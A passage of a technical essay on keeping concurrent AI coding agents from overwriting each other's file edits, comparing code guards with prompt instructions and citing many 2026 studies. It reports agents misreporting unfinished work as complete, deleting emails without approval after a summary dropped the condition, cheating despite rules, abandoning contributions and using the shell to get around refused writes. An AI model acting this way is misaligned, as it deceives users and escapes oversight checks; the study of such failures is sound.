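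Some agents give up after a refused write. An early version of Foundation used Git to resolve conflicts, and Escriva lists eight calls in which an agent abandoned its update. Three followed repeated conflicts and four followed a stale read. The update was unnecessary only in the eighth. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." The shared page is unharmed, but the agent's contribution is missing. A harness could show the user every refused write that was not followed by a successful one.

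A refused write has not changed the file, whereas a write that times out may or may not have taken effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a wrapper that checks the outside state before it allows a retry. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicated actions in every setting tested. When a file write times out, the harness can compare the file's current hash with the hash of the text it tried to write. If they match, it doesn't need to retry.

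### Livelock and deadlock

When two agents each have several edits to make to the same file, they can keep making each other's copies stale. A's edit makes B's copy stale, so B rereads and edits, and then A has to reread. The edits get through, but each takes extra steps. STORM's short reservation for the refused agent reduces this. The problem is worse when a refused write restarts the whole task, because faster agents can write first on every attempt a slow agent makes. At a 63% risk of failure per attempt, about one task in ten would fail five times in a row.

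In a livelock, the agents keep working but never finish. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which agent A has to set x to half of y and agent B has to set y to half of x. If both values start at 8 and A finishes before B starts, x ends at 4 and y at 2. But if the harness notifies each agent of the other's writes and each updates its own value in response, A sets x to 4, B sets y to 2, A sets x to 1, B sets y to 0.5, and the updates continue indefinitely.

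Deadlock is the corresponding problem with locks. Agents A and B both read schema.sql and migrate.py and take shared locks on them. A then needs an exclusive lock on migrate.py, and B needs one on schema.sql. Each waits for the other to release its shared lock, so neither can continue. The harness has to pick one agent, undo its work and restart it. Lyu and colleagues counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial when they used locks on workloads with frequent conflicts.

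Foundation avoids deadlock with an old database rule called wound-wait. If an older batch needs a page that a younger one has locked, the younger one has to release it. If a younger batch needs a page that an older one has locked, it waits. Since only younger batches wait for older ones, they can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. A batch that loses a lock keeps its original timestamp when it retries, so it gains priority as newer batches arrive.

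Foundation departs from the usual rule by keeping whatever the interrupted batch has already written. This preserves reasoning that has already been paid for, and a wiki with only half of a batch's facts is still useful. Doing the same with code would be risky, because a half-finished column rename leaves the repository broken.

### What the refusal message contains

ShiftGuard's researchers tested how the wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues took 1,839 blocked proposals from four small models. In every case the change had made the action unsafe, so any retry was a mistake. Each model received four versions of the message:

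| Model | Version changed, with a copy of the state that may lag | Version changed, with the true state | Precondition failed, with the true state | Failed clause and its current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.5% | 86.7% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemma4-8B | 43.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 48.2% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

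Each percentage is the share of refusals after which the model tried the unsafe action again. For the three models other than Llama combined, the true state alone cut unsafe retries from about 31% to 5%. The true state had little effect on Llama until the message explained that a precondition had failed. Llama's results therefore distort the bottom row, which suggests that the true state and the word "precondition" were about equally helpful.

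Naming the clause brought a further drop of 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. Since every retry in the test was unsafe, the results also don't show whether clearer messages would discourage an agent from retrying when it should. The guard stayed on throughout, so the message affected only how many useless attempts followed.

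The position of the error message also affects how models recover. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The tests left the error in the tool's result or repeated it in a note, and kept or removed the failed call. When the call was removed, Llama models often failed to stop and tell the user about errors that no retry could fix. Keeping the call and adding the note as a new user turn avoided this, although this arrangement wasn't the best for every model.

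This seems to contradict Gumaan's finding that the text of a failed call makes repetition more likely. But the models differ greatly in size, and both studies support adding a clear description of the failure.

On one benchmark, the note in a new turn raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another, it made no measurable difference. Woo and colleagues' software had to infer the type of error from the error text, and a program given the exact type did better still. A harness that refuses an edit always has the reason for the refusal, so it can use the better method.

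*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a harness whose designers found that agents often apologised after an error instead of recovering from it. The harness now matches each error to one of six categories, including a mismatch between an edit and the file, and adds specific guidance just before the model's next step. After three failed attempts to recover from the same error, it stops adding guidance, and the agent can move on or ask the user.

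When a stale edit is refused, the error message should say that the file is unchanged, name the failed condition, include the current text, and request a new edit based on that text. The harness can also reject an identical edit to the same version without repeating the check, and refer the problem to the user after a few such attempts.

### CoAgent's notices

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, replaces most refusals with notices. Writes take effect immediately, and agents whose earlier reads they affect get a chance to repair their work. The protocol prevents livelock by fixing an order for the agents before they start:

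1. At launch, the harness gives each agent a rank. The final result has to be the one that the agents would have produced by running one after another in rank order.
2. When an agent reads a file, it gets the text as left by agents ranked before it and by its own writes. The harness leaves out anything written by agents ranked after it.
3. When an agent writes, the change takes effect at once. If an agent ranked after it has already read that file, the harness sends that agent a notice with the new value.
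4. The notified agent decides whether the change affects its plan. If so, it repairs the steps that depended on the old value and leaves the rest alone.
5. The run ends when no agent has anything left to write and no notice is waiting.

In the column rename example, if agent B is ranked first and renames the column after agent A has read schema.sql and written its step for "email", A gets a notice and changes one word in the step. If A is ranked first, it gets the old text of schema.sql even if B has already renamed the column, so it writes "email". B had searched migrate.py, so it gets a notice and updates the new step too. In both cases, the two files end up with the same column name.

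In the halving example, the agent ranked first sets x to 4 and never gets a notice about y. The other agent may set y to 4 using the old value of x, but after one notice it changes y to 2 and finishes.

### Undoing writes

Writes can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the agent ranked second adds a line to a change log before the agent ranked first adds its own. CoAgent removes the second agent's line, adds the first agent's, and then restores the second agent's below it. If the second agent had instead replaced a setting outright, its value would be the final one in either order, so CoAgent only records the first agent's write and doesn't apply it.

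So that changes can be undone, every tool that writes has three parts. The first saves what is needed to restore the old state, the second makes the change, and the third reverses it. Saving the old text is enough for a file, but a tool that deletes a database has to save the tables and their contents first.

CoAgent holds actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every agent with an earlier rank has committed. Atomix holds back messages in a similar way.

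Undoing a write doesn't undo work that others have based on it. Khan tested this with supervisor agents that sometimes withdrew a plan after another agent had begun to use it, which happened in 120 sessions. A runtime that tracked which work depended on the plan prevented the resulting error in all of them, while the version without tracking did not.

If a person has saved migrate.py in an ordinary editor since the agent's write, reversing that write by restoring the old text would erase the person's changes. The harness should therefore reverse a write only if the file still has the hash that the write produced.

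### The assumptions behind the proof

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable in rank order. The proof depends on three assumptions about the agents:

- An agent that runs alone, from a state that suits its task, succeeds. Every possible order of the tasks also has to leave each agent such a state.
- Agents act on shared state only through registered tools, stay within the reads and writes those tools declare, and deal with each notice before their next action.
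- A notified agent correctly recognises whether the change matters, and rewrites exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

The first of the argument's two steps compares the real run with an imaginary one in which every read and write happens once, at its agent's place in the order. The files match in both runs because the harness keeps all writes in rank order. The reads match because an agent that repairs its work correctly ends up as if it had read the new value from the start.

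The second step draws the dependency graph of the imaginary run. If an arrow leads from task T to task U, then

rank(T) < rank(U).

Ranks rise along every arrow, so no path can return to its starting point. Without a cycle, the run is serializable.

A harness can enforce much of the second assumption by giving agents no other way to write, so they can't have an unrestricted shell. CoAgent therefore uses a separate agent to build declared tools on request. In a test on 71 cluster-repair tasks, this agent built 25 tools and the main agent solved 63 tasks, while an agent with an ordinary shell solved 45. Some of the gain came from the list of available tools, which helped the main agent work out what to check.

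No harness can enforce the third assumption, because it concerns the model's judgement. If the model dismisses a notice that mattered, the guarantee fails and no error appears.

### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues wrote a conflicting second task for each of five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks. They ran every pair ten times with each method, using the model DeepSeek v4 Flash. The last column gives the times for the canary run, in which one agent copied a faulty setting while another was repairing it.

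| Method | Speed relative to one after another | Tokens relative to one after another | Canary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.2 s, correct |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 31.8 s, wrong |
| Locks held for the whole task | 1.04 | above 1 | 53.1 s, correct |
| Restart after a conflict | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s, correct |

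Without coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's accuracy was about five percentage points lower than that of running the tasks one at a time, because in 5 of 100 trials an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered.

In the canary run with locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the one that had to restart spent about 21 seconds waiting. With restarts, an agent threw away about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, the agent received a notice, reread the setting and corrected it with one call, 6.4 seconds after the change.

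Lyu and colleagues provide strong evidence against restarting agents but less evidence about refusing single writes, because they didn't test a guard that refuses one edit and leaves the agent's context intact. All their workloads had just two agents and a built-in conflict, and none involved editing a code repository.

### Mandatory refusals and advisory notices

Lyu and colleagues call locks and restarts mandatory because the harness imposes the remedy. Their own method sends the agent a notice and lets it choose the remedy, so they call it advisory. They argue for notices because an agent can ignore a harmless conflict, such as the new log line in CLAUDE.md. Some shared state, such as a running cluster, also can't be held in a private copy until a check passes.

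The argument for refusing a write, rather than only advising the model, is that a refusal limits the harm when the model makes a mistake. In ShiftGuard's test, the models retried an unsafe action after 48% of the least informative messages, and the guard prevented harm by refusing again. If the messages had only been advice, each of those retries would have done damage. Users can see the time wasted by a needless refusal, but a fault left by a wrongly dismissed notice may not surface until weeks later. CoAgent's 5% came from an inexpensive model. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they haven't measured this.

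With notices, the shared files can also be wrong for a while. Between B's rename and A's repair, migrate.py refers to a column that doesn't exist, and a test run or deployment that starts then will use the broken file. A guard on A's write doesn't remove this risk if A wrote first, but it stops A from adding a step that is already out of date. A hash check also catches changes that people make in their own editors, which a notice system misses if it sees only calls to its own tools.

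The two approaches combine well for file edits. The harness refuses any write whose read set is stale, shows the agent what has changed, and updates the read set once the agent has received the new text. If the change doesn't matter, the agent sends the same edit again, which takes one model step instead of a whole task. At the rate of change used above, an agent with 40 files in its read set has only about a 3% chance of another conflict during a 30-second step.

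The agent still decides whether the change matters, so it can make the same mistake as in CoAgent. The guard ensures only that the agent has received the current text before its edit takes effect. For irreversible actions, and for rules a program can test, such as keeping one backend switched on, the harness should also check the condition itself and refuse the write if it isn't met, whatever the agent concludes.

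## Instructions in the prompt compared with guards in code

A guard and an instruction can express the same rule, but they provide different things. A correct guard with condition P guarantees that

if a write passes through the guard and takes effect, P is true at that moment.

This is true of every such write, regardless of which model produced it or how long its context was. But the guarantee covers only P, and only writes that pass through the guard.

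An instruction in the prompt changes how likely the model is to follow a rule, but it does not guarantee that any single write will comply. Instructions are still useful because they can express conditions that no program can test. For example, "Don't change behaviour that customers rely on" cannot be written as a comparison of hashes.

Anthropic makes this distinction in its Claude Code documentation. The harness loads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, at the start of every conversation, but Claude treats it as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic says Claude follows instructions more consistently when they are specific and concise. For blocking an action regardless of what Claude decides, Anthropic tells users to write a PreToolUse hook, which runs before a tool call.

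### STORM's results on Commit0-Lite

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for shared files. Their system, STORM, refuses a write if anything the agent has read is out of date. They used Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries that lack most of their code, which agents must write so that the libraries' tests pass. In the multi-agent runs, a manager agent divided each library among up to four others, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

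| Arrangement | Weighted score | Average per library |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.7 | 66.4 |
| Several agents, instructions to stay apart | 24.0 | 65.4 |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 24.6 | 63.8 |
| Several agents, checked writes (STORM) | 46.2 | 82.5 |

The weighted score is the percentage of all tests that passed, so libraries with thousands of tests dominate it. The other score is the mean of the libraries' pass rates.

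The guard accounts for only part of the 22-point gap between instructions and STORM. STORM also required agents to put a one-line comment above every block they changed, giving their name and the purpose of the change. When Liu and colleagues dropped this rule and kept the guard, the weighted score fell to 26.6 and the average to 70.9. On the weighted score, the guard without the comments was therefore only 2.6 points ahead of instructions to stay apart, and on the average it was 5.5 points ahead.

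Most of the gap thus depended on the comments, and the rule about comments is an instruction in the prompt. A run with the comments but no guard would show whether they help alone or only with checked writes.

STORM's agents also had instructions to edit only their own files and to check, before modifying a file, that no other agent had changed it. The comparison is therefore between instructions alone and instructions combined with a guard and comments. STORM's agents also worked in one folder, so each read returned the others' latest work, whereas agents in worktrees couldn't see each other's work until the merge.

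The manager's planning also varied between runs. In a worktree run on the jinja library, the manager rejected a change because of a merge conflict in utils.py. In the matching STORM run, it assigned that file and a closely related one to the same agent from the start, and the related tasks went through without a rejection, partly because of this better planning.

STORM also beat worktrees on the weighted score with two other models, by 61.4 to 16.7 with Qwen 3.6 Plus and by 32.3 to 18.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But with both models, a single agent had a higher average per library than STORM. On PaperBench, where agents reimplement research papers, STORM beat worktrees by only 1.4 points with Sonnet 4.6.

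Results for single libraries varied widely. With Sonnet 4.6, 99.7% of chardet's tests passed with one agent, 22.1% with STORM and 0.3% with worktrees. When results for one library can vary this much, a difference of two or three points over 16 libraries could easily be due to chance.

Many of STORM's remaining failures came after the guard had correctly accepted a write. In nearly all failed runs, agents had changed files outside their assigned task, or the guard had accepted changes to the same file from several tasks. Each write was based on current text, but the changes didn't fit together. Comments that explain an agent's purpose can help with this problem, which a version check can't address.

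### How often agents follow standing rules

Many repositories contain a file of standing instructions for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) compares such files with the Git commits that agents then made in real projects. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a test script for each one it could, which gave 2,053 instructions that applied to at least one commit.

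On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the Git commits to which it applied. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed only 8.3% some of the time. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents still followed 86% either always or never.

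The figures are rough because only 71% of the 94 scripts the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly. Some scripts treated an example from the rules file as the requirement, which understates compliance. Others passed a Git commit by default when they found no evidence, which overstates it.

If agents treat a rule about rereading files the way they treat these instructions, a given agent will probably follow it nearly always or hardly ever. The team has to find out which from the harness's log of tool calls, because Git commits don't record file reads. The log shows whether the agent read each file again before writing to it.

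In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether Claude Code would follow a rule that is hard to misunderstand. The rule, written in CLAUDE.md, was to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to between 60% and 68% of functions, depending on the length of the file, and no function had it when the rule was absent.

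Following common advice about how to write instruction files made no detectable difference to compliance. McMillan varied the length of CLAUDE.md from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around in it, split the instructions across several files, and added a contradictory instruction in another file. The coding task mattered much more. Compliance was above 80% on two tasks that each needed only about one function, and 45% on a task that changed an existing sidebar.

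Compliance also depends on the type of rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules for contributions made with AI. Compliance varied for rules that add a step. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for example, carried out required checks in 42% of cases and disclosed the use of AI in 37%. None of the agents ever followed rules that required them to refuse a task or hand it over.

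One reason is that the agents rarely saw the rules. When nothing pointed them to the relevant policy file, they opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the disclosure rule in the prompt raised Sonnet's rate to 77%. But quoting the rule that called for refusal left three agents at 0% and raised the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, only to 10%.

This suggests that an instruction about stale files should add a step, such as "read the file again before you edit it", and not just forbid a write. The evidence is indirect, because the agents that never refused would have had to give up the whole task, not just delay one edit.

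### The same rules as text and as checks

*ContextCov* (2026) compares prompt instructions with code guards for project rules in general. It describes a system that turns the instructions in AGENTS.md into programs. Some of these programs block forbidden shell commands before they run. Others inspect the code and report violations to the agent, which then has up to five rounds to correct them.

In the test, an agent using GPT-5.2 worked on 300 repair tasks in 12 Python projects, with AGENTS.md in its context in every condition.

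| Feedback to the agent | Patches without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| A second language model reviews the patch | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column is biased towards the checks, because the same programs that gave the feedback also counted the violations. The number of tasks solved doesn't have this bias, because the projects' own tests measured it. It shows that the checks didn't stop the agent from solving tasks and may have helped.

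The result was 88.3% rather than 100% because the source code checks gave feedback instead of acting as guards. They only reported problems, and the agent could run out of rounds before fixing them. All the remaining violations were in source code. None involved commands, because the system blocked prohibited commands outright.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file with a gate, a small program that blocks forbidden requests to a test service. Behind the gate, the agents tried to do something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every such request. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs that had no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules. Because of an error in the script that started the runs, Dhuri never tested the rules file against this service without the gate,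 so the experiment doesn't show how many attempts the file alone would have prevented.

### Long sessions and summarized context

An agent's compliance can fall during a session. In McMillan's experiment, the odds that Sonnet 4.6 would add the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that started with an 80% chance of adding the comment would have about a 56% chance after 20 more functions.

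The real decline was uneven. One task showed no overall trend, but in a task that built an analytics page, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% late in the session. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation, though the same pattern appeared in a second code base and with Claude Opus 4.6.

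In longer sessions, the instruction can disappear. When the context is nearly full, most harnesses have a model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. A rule that was only in the conversation is then lost unless the summary repeats it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how instructions are lost when an agent's context is repeatedly summarized. The agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, and the first message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. The losses add up because each summary builds on the one before, and they happened even though the harness specifically told the model to keep constraints that should persist.

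On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. These omissions don't explain the cheating in these runs, however, because it began before the first summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6% of the statements about what to build, compared with 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover much of what it was building from the files on disk, but an instruction such as "reread before you edit" may exist only in the conversation.

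*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports heavier losses, with at most 28.6% of side constraints surviving on a set of software tasks. Salle and colleagues note that this study used mostly open models and simulated the compaction. In one of the study's examples, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed at first, but the summary then left out the condition, and the agent deleted ten emails without approval when the user asked it to continue.

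A harness can prevent this loss by reinserting the standing rules after every summary. Salle and colleagues' set-up summarized only the conversation and left the system prompt in place, so a rule in the system prompt would have survived. Guards don't have this problem. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* states that hooks bypass compaction entirely because their configuration is outside the model's main context.

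### Cautionary prompts

The experiments so far concern rules about coding style or conduct, but Zheng and colleagues tested a prompt about staleness. They repeated their ShiftGuard runs with three small models, adding an instruction to consider stale data, uncertain earlier writes and other programs' changes before acting.

| Model | Declined to act, before → after | Unsafe actions, before → after |
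|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 0% → 0% | 41.7% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% → 0% | 41.7% → 41.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.8% → 26.6% | 34.6% → 30.1% |

The two models that never declined caused harm in every case where the state had changed in a harmful way, which was 41.7% of the test. Phi-4-mini became more cautious, but it also declined safe actions, and its rate of safely completed tasks fell from 51.9% to 49.3%. The prompt told the models to be careful about changes but gave them no way to detect them.

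The models in this test had to answer from the state they were given and couldn't read it again, so the result is weak evidence about whether an instruction to reread would work. The result may also not apply to larger models, although rewritten prompts made little difference to GPT-4o in Lilienthal and Hong's test.

As in the test of refusal messages, showing the models the true state helped more but didn't replace the guard. In 432 cases that a version guard would have refused, 6.9% of the models' new decisions were still unsafe.

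### The chance of a silent overwrite

Even a small rate of non-compliance matters over many writes. Suppose an agent makes 500 whole-file writes, and in 2% of cases somebody has changed the file since the agent first read it. The prompt tells the agent to reread each file before writing, and it does so 99% of the time. A write silently erases somebody's work if the file has changed and the agent skips the reread. If the two are independent, the probability for one write is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the chance of at least one such loss is

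1 − (1 − 0.0002)^500 ≈ 9.5%,

or about 10%. For n writes, a stale share s and a compliance rate c, the formula is

1 − (1 − s(1 − c))^n.

| Compliance with the reread instruction | Expected overwrites in 500 writes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

The 60% row is close to the averages that Voria and colleagues and McMillan found for other rules. Agents may well follow an instruction to reread more often, since rereading also helps with the task, but a team needs about 99.9% compliance to reduce the risk to 1%.

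Failures may also cluster. Suppose the agent always rereads in 99 sessions out of 100, but never does in the other one because a summary dropped the rule. Compliance is still 99% overall. If all 500 writes belong to one session, the chance of any overwrite falls to about 1%, but an affected session would have about ten. The expected number of overwrites is 0.1 whether or not failures cluster.

The calculation overstates the protection the instruction provides because it assumes that rereading a file rules out a stale write. The file can still change while the model composes its edit. At the rate used earlier, 0.1 changes per file per hour, a 30-second gap between the reread and the write gives each write a 0.08% chance of being stale. Over 500 writes, the chance of at least one overwrite is about 34%, even if the agent never skips a reread.

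A guard that checks the target's version stamp and writes in one indivisible step prevents all silent overwrites in the writes it covers. Part of the remaining risk comes from writes it doesn't cover. If 5% of the agent's writes go through shell commands that bypass the guard, and nothing else protects them, the chance of at least one overwrite is 39%, the same as with an instruction that the agent follows 95% of the time. The formula is the same, but c now stands for coverage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in STORM, which can detect a file change made through the shell afterwards but can't block it.

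However, a guard's coverage is easier to control than an agent's compliance with instructions. A team can test for editing routes that bypass the guard and close them, and coverage doesn't depend on a rule staying in the context. It can still fall if an agent switches to the shell after the guard refuses an edit.

The remaining risk is that a guard checks the wrong condition, in which case it makes the same mistake every time. If it relies on a counter that doesn't increase when a person saves a file in their own editor, it accepts every write that would erase such a save. If it checks only the target file's stamp, it accepts every edit that depends on an outdated version of another file.

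### What instructions do better

Changing an instruction means editing a sentence, and the new rule applies from the next session, while a guard has to be written, tested and maintained. ContextCov reduces that work by having a model write the checks, and it produced 788 from the 12 projects' instruction files. But when people examined a sample of the violations that the checks reported in existing code, about 17% were false alarms.

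Guards also block safe work when a rule has exceptions that the code doesn't include. ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere, even if the rule was meant for only one part of the project. A model that reads the same rule in context may apply it more sensibly. Version guards have a similar weakness when they block harmless edits.

Some rules can only be checked by understanding what the code means. One rule in *ContextCov* forbids agents from using another component's storage keys and requires them to define a proper interface instead. To check this, a program would have to identify storage keys and determine which component each piece of code belongs to. The system therefore uses a language model to judge whether code follows such rules, and it issues only warnings for violations.

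Instructions can also do damage, usually by affecting work they weren't meant for. Dhuri's rules file contained instructions to do exactly what the task required and to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request. The two rules conflicted on these tasks. Three of the four agents followed the task and lost less than 2.5 percentage points on hidden tests. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported that the work was complete even though it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Those steps came from only four repositories, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

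Better models may need fewer guards. Claude Opus 4.7 added McMillan's comment to 82% of functions, compared with 68% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55% for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different settings. Anthropic has relaxed some of Claude Code's file checks for newer models.

This argument works best for mistakes that come from forgetting or misunderstanding a rule. It works less well for stale files, because no model can know about a change that happened after its last read. A better model may reread more often and notice more inconsistencies, but the file can still change between the last read and the write.

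### Using both

Guards suit rules that a program can test and whose violation is harmful or hard to notice. The rule against silent overwrites is a good example, since a program can check it just by comparing two stamps. Instructions suit rules about purpose, style and design, and rules that change often.

An instruction is still useful where a guard exists. If an agent rereads a file it hasn't read recently before editing it, the guard will refuse fewer edits, which saves the tokens and time of a second attempt. The prompt can also tell the agent to use the guarded edit tool instead of the shell, and to reread the file if it has to use the shell. If the guard covers 95% of the 500 writes and the agent rereads before 99% of the others, the chance of a silent overwrite falls from 39% to about 0.5%. This again ignores changes after the reread, and it assumes that the two failures are independent.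 They may not be, because an agent that uses the shell to get around a refusal may also be less likely to reread.

The guard can in turn make the instruction more effective. A refusal message puts the rule into the context just when it applies, even if an earlier summary left it out. Disclosure rose sharply when researchers quoted the rule, which suggests that timely reminders help.

A team that isn't sure whether a rule needs a guard can start with an instruction and a check that only records violations. The team can then see from the log how often agents break the rule and how often a guard would have blocked safe work. If violations are rare and easy to repair, the instruction may be enough. If a violation could destroy a colleague's unsaved or uncommitted work, starting with the guard makes more sense, because the first recorded violation may be a permanent loss.

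## Which guard stops which agent failure

Each guard tests one condition, so choosing a guard for a failure requires knowing which condition is false when that failure happens. The table lists the weakest sufficient guard for each failure, because stronger guards also block more harmless edits. These guards work only on writes that pass through them.

| Failure | False precondition | Weakest guard that stops it | What an instruction can do | What still gets through |
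|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | The target is still at the version the agent read | Compare-and-swap on the target | Make the agent reread just before it writes | Edits that rely on old copies of other files |
| Stale dependency | Every file the agent read is still at the version it saw | Read-set check | Make the agent reread the files it relies on | Facts the agent never read |
| Write skew | The other file that justified the write is unchanged | Read-set check and write under one lock | Have the agents take turns | Rules that involve files neither agent read |
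| Phantom | The agent's search still returns the same matches | Repeated search, plus a read-set check on whoever adds the new item | Make the agent search again before it finishes | Uses that the search can't match, such as a name the program builds while running |
| Misremembered text | The quoted passage occurs in the file | Exact match | Make the agent view the lines before quoting them | A correct quotation of code the agent has misunderstood |
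| Ambiguous match | The passage occurs only once | Count of matches | Make the agent quote more lines | A unique match in the wrong place |
| Half-finished multi-file change | Every file passes its check before the first write | Check of all files, then a commit with a journal | Make the agent look for missing pieces afterwards | Programs that read the files during the commit |
| Out-of-scope edit | Every change is within the user's limits | Comparison of the staged edit with a contract | State the limits | Unwanted changes that the contract allows |

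A harness can cover all eight failures with fewer than eight guards. Committing all the files as one unit, under a lock and with a journal, covers the first four rows and the half-finished change if the harness also repeats the agent's searches. An edit tool that requires exactly one match covers misremembered text and ambiguous matches. Only the out-of-scope edit requires information from outside the files, because a repository doesn't record what the user asked for.

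### An agent working alone

Some accidents happen even when the agent is the only writer. It is wrong about the state of the files because it never looked at them or didn't notice that an earlier step had failed.

An agent asked to write a README may compose the whole text without checking whether the project already has one. The harness can require

```
not exists(f) or (f in read_set and stamp(f) == read_set[f])
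```

before any whole-file write. This allows new files and refuses to replace a file that the agent hasn't read. The check has to be in a program that knows what the agent has read.

The condition can also be true when the agent no longer has the text, because the stamp may still match after the harness has summarized the conversation and dropped the file's contents from the context. After a summary, the harness should therefore treat the file as unread when deciding whether to allow an overwrite. It should keep the old stamp for the read-set check, because the summary may contain facts from the file.

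When the agent means to create a file, the condition is simply

```
not exists(f)
```

The operating system should check whether the name is already taken as part of creating the file. A harness that checks its own list of names can miss a match, because Windows and most Macs treat Helpers.py and helpers.py as the same file by default. If the name is taken, the refusal should include the existing file's text so that the agent can edit that file instead. Checking the name won't stop the agent from writing a second copy of the same functions under a different name.

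Moving files is riskier than it looks because the usual move command does two different things. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If the destination doesn't exist, the command renames the file to that name. An agent that fails to create the folder and carries on has therefore changed the meaning of every move that follows. The condition for each move is

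```
is_directory(d) and not exists(d + "/" + name(f))
```

The earlier step was supposed to create the destination folder. A move tool that takes the folder as a separate parameter can check that it exists before every move. In many shells, joining the create and move commands with `&&` prevents the move if the first command returns a failure status.

### Applying a change twice

When a write times out, the agent doesn't know whether it took effect. Resending it is safe if the operation is idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once:

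f(f(s)) = f(s),

where s is the state of the files and f is the operation. Replacing a whole file is idempotent. Appending a line isn't, and neither is an insertion that leaves the quoted text in place.

Idempotency doesn't make a retry safe if someone else can write to the file between the two attempts. Suppose an agent replaces version 7 of migrate.py with version 8, but the harness's reply is lost. A person then corrects a date format and saves version 9. If the agent resends its text, it overwrites the correction.

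Compare-and-swap refuses the second attempt because the file is no longer at version 7. However, the agent still can't tell whether its first attempt worked. The current text matches neither version 7 nor the text it sent. A record of completed operations settles the question:

```
operation_id not in applied_operations
```

The harness gives each write an identifier before the first attempt and stores it in the same journal entry as the change. If a write arrives with an identifier already in the journal, the harness returns the original result and leaves the file alone. This works best if the harness resends the write itself under the original identifier, because if the model sends the edit again as a new call, the harness can't easily distinguish a repeat from a second edit that happens to be the same.

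*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes building such safeguards into the reusable skills that agents call, so that the model doesn't have to manage them. These safeguards include idempotency keys, a log written before each action, saved checkpoints and automatic steps to compensate for actions that can't be rolled back. An idempotency key helps with an outside service only if the service also stores it. Otherwise the harness has to check with the service whether the first request went through.

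Small design choices can determine whether repeating a call does harm. The tool server built by Agyemang and colleagues lets an agent send a long file in numbered pieces. Sending piece 5 twice does no harm because the second copy replaces the first. The server also has a call that chooses the next number, so the model doesn't have to count. If that call saves piece 5 but the reply is lost, and the agent repeats the call, the server saves the same text again as piece 6. The server should catch the extra piece when it assembles the file, since it compares the number of pieces with the expected total.

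Leftovers from an abandoned attempt cause a similar problem. While Agyemang and colleagues were using the server to write their own paper, pieces from an earlier attempt got mixed with new ones, and the resulting file contained its opening section twice. Requiring the set of pieces to be empty at the start would have blocked the new attempt until someone cleared the old pieces. The server can now preview the assembled text before writing it, but the agent has to request the preview and notice the repetition.

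### Resuming from an old plan

Agents often leave a plan for a later session, with a list of finished and remaining steps. By the time another agent picks it up, the files may have changed, or somebody may have done the remaining steps. As with notes from earlier sessions, the basic condition is that everything the plan was based on is the same:

```
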